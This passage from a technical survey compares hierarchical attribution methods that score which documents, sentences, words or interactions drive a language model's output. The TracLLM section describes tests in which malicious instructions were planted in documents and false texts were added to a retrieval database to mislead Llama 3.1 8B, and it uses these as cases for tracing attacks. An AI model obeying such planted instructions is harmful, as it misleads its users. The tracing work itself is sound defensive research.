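AttriBoT adds two further speedups. It stores the model's internal results for the text before the masked sentence, since those don't change, which made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to estimate the probability of the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. With all the speedups combined, Liu and colleagues computed scores more than 300 times as fast as with plain leave-one-out, though the fastest settings were less accurate.

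TextGenSHAP, by Enouen and colleagues, uses Shapley values to score documents, then sentences, then words. For a question with ten documents, computing ordinary Shapley values from 100 random orders took 12 to 20 hours on T5 models, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. Part of the speedup comes from guessing that the model will repeat an answer it gave to another masked input, and checking that guess in one step instead of generating the answer token by token.

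They also used the document scores to reorder search results. On one set of questions, this raised their measure of recall from 84.2 to 88.5, but reordering by attention weights raised it to 88.4. On another set, with the original relevance labels, the Shapley scores lowered recall from 80.2 to 77.3. Attention weights are much easier to compute, so these results give little reason to use Shapley values for reordering.

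MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, differs at step 4. It divides the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, leaves the other sentences in the text as whole units, and scores this mix of units. The smaller units therefore keep their original context. To limit computation, MExGen's version of LIME masks only a few units at a time and keeps the number of masked texts proportional to the number of units.

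This version beat SHAP's partition explainer by 1.0 to 4.0 points in deletion tests on all five combinations of model and data. The models had between 306 million and 20 billion parameters. Leave-one-out with the same units came within 1.3 points of this version on three of the five combinations, so the choice of units may matter about as much as the scoring formula. Hong and Roth later ran MExGen on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, computing word scores only inside the top-ranked sentence.

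### Searching for the passages behind an answer

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is designed to find the K passages that contributed most to an answer. This can help investigate an attack in which someone has hidden false information or instructions in the model's input, or explain an ordinary mistake. For example, when Google's AI summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, the source was a joke on Reddit.

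TracLLM halves the text repeatedly until it has more than K groups. It scores the groups, keeps the best K, splits each in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25 and reaches single passages after five more rounds of at most ten groups each, so it computes at most 58 group scores. Estimating Shapley values from five random orders would take about 290 runs, compared with 1,000 for scoring all 200 passages directly, and the later runs use shorter texts.

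In TracLLM, Wang and colleagues also average only the largest effects of each passage, for example the top 20%. Suppose the question is whether Alice is taller than Charlie, and one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Adding either passage has a large effect only if the other is already there, so an ordinary average dilutes that effect. Averaging only the largest effects makes such passages easier to find, but the scores no longer divide up the model's output, and a passage with a few large effects that are only noise will also rank higher.

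They tested the search on Llama 3.1 8B. For MuSiQue, they inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in each long document. For NQ, they added five false texts per question to the database that supplied the model's 50 passages. The table shows the share of reported passages that were malicious and the time per answer in seconds.

| Method | MuSiQue | Time | NQ | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
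| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| Asking the model for citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |

Running the model on each passage alone does almost as well as TracLLM in about 1% of the time, largely because each malicious text in these attacks can usually produce the wrong answer by itself. This is the easiest case for scoring passages alone and the hardest for leave-one-out, because four others remain when one is removed. The table therefore provides little evidence about answers that depend on a combination of passages, for which TracLLM's extra computation should be more useful.

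### When the search discards the wrong passages

Suppose the score is 1 if the model gives the original answer and 0 otherwise. The model may need both passages to give that answer, as with the two facts about height, or either passage may be enough on its own. The scores for each passage in these two cases are as follows.

| Scoring method | Answer needs both passages | Either passage is enough |
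| --- | --- | --- |
| Each passage alone | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A search based on leave-one-out will miss two interchangeable passages if they are in different groups, because both groups score 0 in the first round. If they are in the same group, the group scores 1 and is kept, but its two halves may then score 0 each. A reader can infer from this drop that the passages can replace each other if the explanation shows both levels, but not if it reports only the final sentence scores.

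Liu and colleagues' search assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. They tested this on HotpotQA and found a correlation of 0.97. The result supports the search, but it also suggests that the scores are nearly additive, and hierarchical attribution is most useful where additivity fails. The test covers only sentences in the same paragraph, whereas HotpotQA's questions often combine facts from different paragraphs. Some paragraphs could also be large exceptions despite the high overall correlation.

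Every scoring method in the table can miss important text when the contents of a group cancel out. A section with one passage that supports the answer and another that opposes it equally may score 0, and the search will then drop both. Smaller starting groups make this less likely but take more computation.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values always finds the responsible passages if the answer appears only when all of them are present, or if any one of them is enough. The proof requires K to be at least the number of responsible passages, and it doesn't cover mixtures of these two cases. Suppose the answer needs passage A together with either B or C. If A and C are in the same group, that group is enough, and adding B's group never changes the result. B's group therefore gets a Shapley value of 0, and the search can discard B even though B could have replaced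 C.

### SPEX: finding a few interactions among many words

Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by never narrowing the text down. Their method, SPEX, keeps all the words or sentences available and looks for the few combinations that account for most of the model's behaviour. It relies on the Fourier transform, which writes the output for any masked text as a sum with one term for each set T of words:

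f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

S is the set of words left in the text. A term counts as plus F(T) if S contains an even number of T's words and as minus F(T) if it contains an odd number. The coefficients F(T) for "not very good" follow from the table of invented scores:

| Set T | F(T) | Set T | F(T) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | −0.125 | not, very | −0.125 |
| not | 1.375 | not, good | −0.875 |
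| very | −0.125 | very, good | 0.125 |
| good | −0.375 | all three | 0.125 |

A single word's Banzhaf value is −2 times its coefficient, which gives −2.75 for "not". A pair's average interaction is 4 times its coefficient, which gives −3.5 for "not" and "good".

Three coefficients are much larger than the rest. If we keep those and set the other five to 0, the sum still reproduces the eight scores with an R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. SPEX assumes that real models are like this on a much larger scale, with a few large coefficients and an enormous number near 0. In this example, however, the shortened sum loses the effect of "very", giving "good" and "very good" the same score of 2.63.

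With 1,000 words, nobody can calculate the coefficients one at a time. SPEX finds the large ones in five steps:

1. It chooses masks in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into a limited number of bins. The model's outputs then reveal the total in each bin.
2. Because most coefficients are close to 0, many bins contain only one large coefficient, and the total is roughly equal to it.
3. SPEX repeats the measurement with a chosen set of words switched from present to absent or the reverse. This changes the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
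4. After several such switches, the pattern of signs identifies the words in the set. SPEX reads the pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy line.
5. It removes the coefficients it has found from the other bins. This can leave more bins with a single large coefficient, so it tries again.

With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX runs the model about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n times for n words, or roughly 38,000 times for 1,000 words. That is a lot for one explanation, but 1,000 words have 166 million groups of three, and SPEX can find groups of up to about five.

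Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs for new masked texts about 20% better than methods that score words or sentences individually. On short inputs, it was about as accurate as methods that check every possible interaction, whose running time grows rapidly with length. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

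Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when a model's behaviour on a text depends on a great many interactions. SPEX also aims specifically to predict the model's outputs for randomly masked texts. When each word has an even chance of being masked, about half the text is missing, so a good fit there doesn't guarantee a good fit when only a few words are missing.

### Boosted trees as a stand-in for the model

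ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy. It masks the input at random, records the outputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. In two of its tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

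Boosted trees suit this job because of the nesting that Butler and colleagues found in real models, where strong interactions usually contain smaller strong ones. A decision tree splits on one word at a time. It might split first on whether "not" is present and then, in each branch, on whether "good" is. It finds their interaction only if the first split already improves its predictions. Suppose a model gives an answer only when exactly one of two passages is present. Neither passage has any effect on average, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the tree's predictions, and the tree can miss the interaction. In simulations, boosted trees did worse on interactions that weren't nested.

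On inputs of 60 to 512 parts, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear fit to the same outputs. As the number of masked texts grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear fit had stopped. With so few runs, SPEX often did worse than the linear fit. ProxySPEX saved less time than it saved runs, because fitting the trees also takes time. It was about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for an image-and-text model. On a large language model, where each run is slow, the speedup should be closer to ten times.

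In 2026, Thies and colleagues developed the idea further with ProxySHAP. ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model, and ProxySHAP can correct for the difference. It also calculates the trees' interactions faster. The work in ProxySPEX can grow fourfold with each additional level of a tree, or about a millionfold over ten levels, whereas ProxySHAP goes through the ends of the branches once for each interaction. Words that never appear on the same branch have an interaction of exactly 0, which keeps the result short even for inputs with more than 1,000 parts.

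When Thies and colleagues explained an image-and-text model on inputs of about 60 to 72 parts, the correction made the calculation roughly ten times slower without improving the result. Explanations of long texts will therefore usually have to rely on the trees alone, so their quality will depend on how well the trees imitate the model. Tuning the trees' settings helped substantially. Many of the tests used tables of data, where the model being explained was often a set of boosted trees and so unusually easy to imitate, but ProxySHAP also did well on language and image models.

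### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Researchers now use the word "hierarchical" for three different things.

| What forms the hierarchy | Methods | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters that merge or split according to the model's behaviour | ACD, HEDGE, HE | A tree with a score for every cluster |
| Documents, paragraphs, sentences and words | TextGenSHAP, MExGen, AttriBoT, TracLLM | Detailed scores for a few parts of the text |
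| Interactions that contain smaller interactions | ProxySPEX | A list of word sets with a number for each |

A search from documents down to words uses its hierarchy mainly to save time. The text's author set the paragraph breaks, so the units don't show how the model combined them. The parts that the search drops never get detailed scores. Scores from different levels can also come from different texts, because AttriBoT and TracLLM shorten the input as they go. A change in score from one level to the next may therefore be due to the missing passages rather than the smaller units.

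ProxySPEX uses the nesting among the model's interactions to find them more easily, but its output is a list of sets rather than a tree. Two sets in the list can overlap without either containing the other, as "not good" and "very good" do, so the list can show combinations that a binary tree would have to leave out.

A list doesn't include the cluster scores, however. A reader can't tell from an interaction of −3.5 between "not" and "good" whether the phrase as a whole is praise or a complaint. They have to add up every entry that bears on the phrase, with the correct signs, and there may be 200 entries. The raw Fourier coefficients are particularly hard to read because "not" has a positive coefficient even though it lowers the score. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both say that interactions are hard for people to interpret and that better displays are needed.

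One could recover a tree from the list. The sum of Fourier terms predicts the output for any masked text, so a program could use it to make HE's 998,001 comparisons without running the language model. The tree would also contain the list's errors. For "not very good", a tree built from only the three largest coefficients would show "very" as having no effect.

### Models that reason before they answer

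Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before answering. This makes the effect of removing a passage ambiguous, because the experimenter can remove it before or after the model reasons. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) draws this distinction for experiments that change a model's context.

Suppose a document gives the date of a meeting as 4 May, and the model notes the date in its reasoning and then answers "4 May". If the experimenter removes the document but keeps the reasoning, the answer may stay just as probable, because the reasoning still contains the date. The document then scores about 0, like any passage that another can replace. Removing the document before the model reasons would show its importance, but the model would have to write new reasoning for each masked input, which takes much longer and brings back the noise from sampling.

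Researchers can partly deal with the noise by studying several chains of reasoning for each question. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) samples 16 per question from gpt-oss-20b and eight from each of its other models. For those models, it computes attributions for at most four chains per question, and only where the full reasoning did better than answering directly. This selection makes sense for a study of how reasoning helps, but the resulting scores don't cover cases in which the reasoning was useless or harmful.

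Reasoning steps can also be scored. AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), divides a chain of thought into steps and estimates how much the log-probability of each step depends on each earlier one. On five data sets and four reasoning models, its scores were consistently more faithful than those of the alternatives. The first and last steps had a special influence, and there were signs that models return to the original input in the middle and later stages of their reasoning.

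AttriCoT uses linear equations, so the effects of earlier steps on a later one add up. Suppose one step finds the width of a room, another finds its length, and a third multiplies them to get the area. The area depends on having both numbers, and a sum of two separate effects can't represent that. A method that scored the two earlier steps as a cluster could show it, but a chain of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs, before counting larger clusters.
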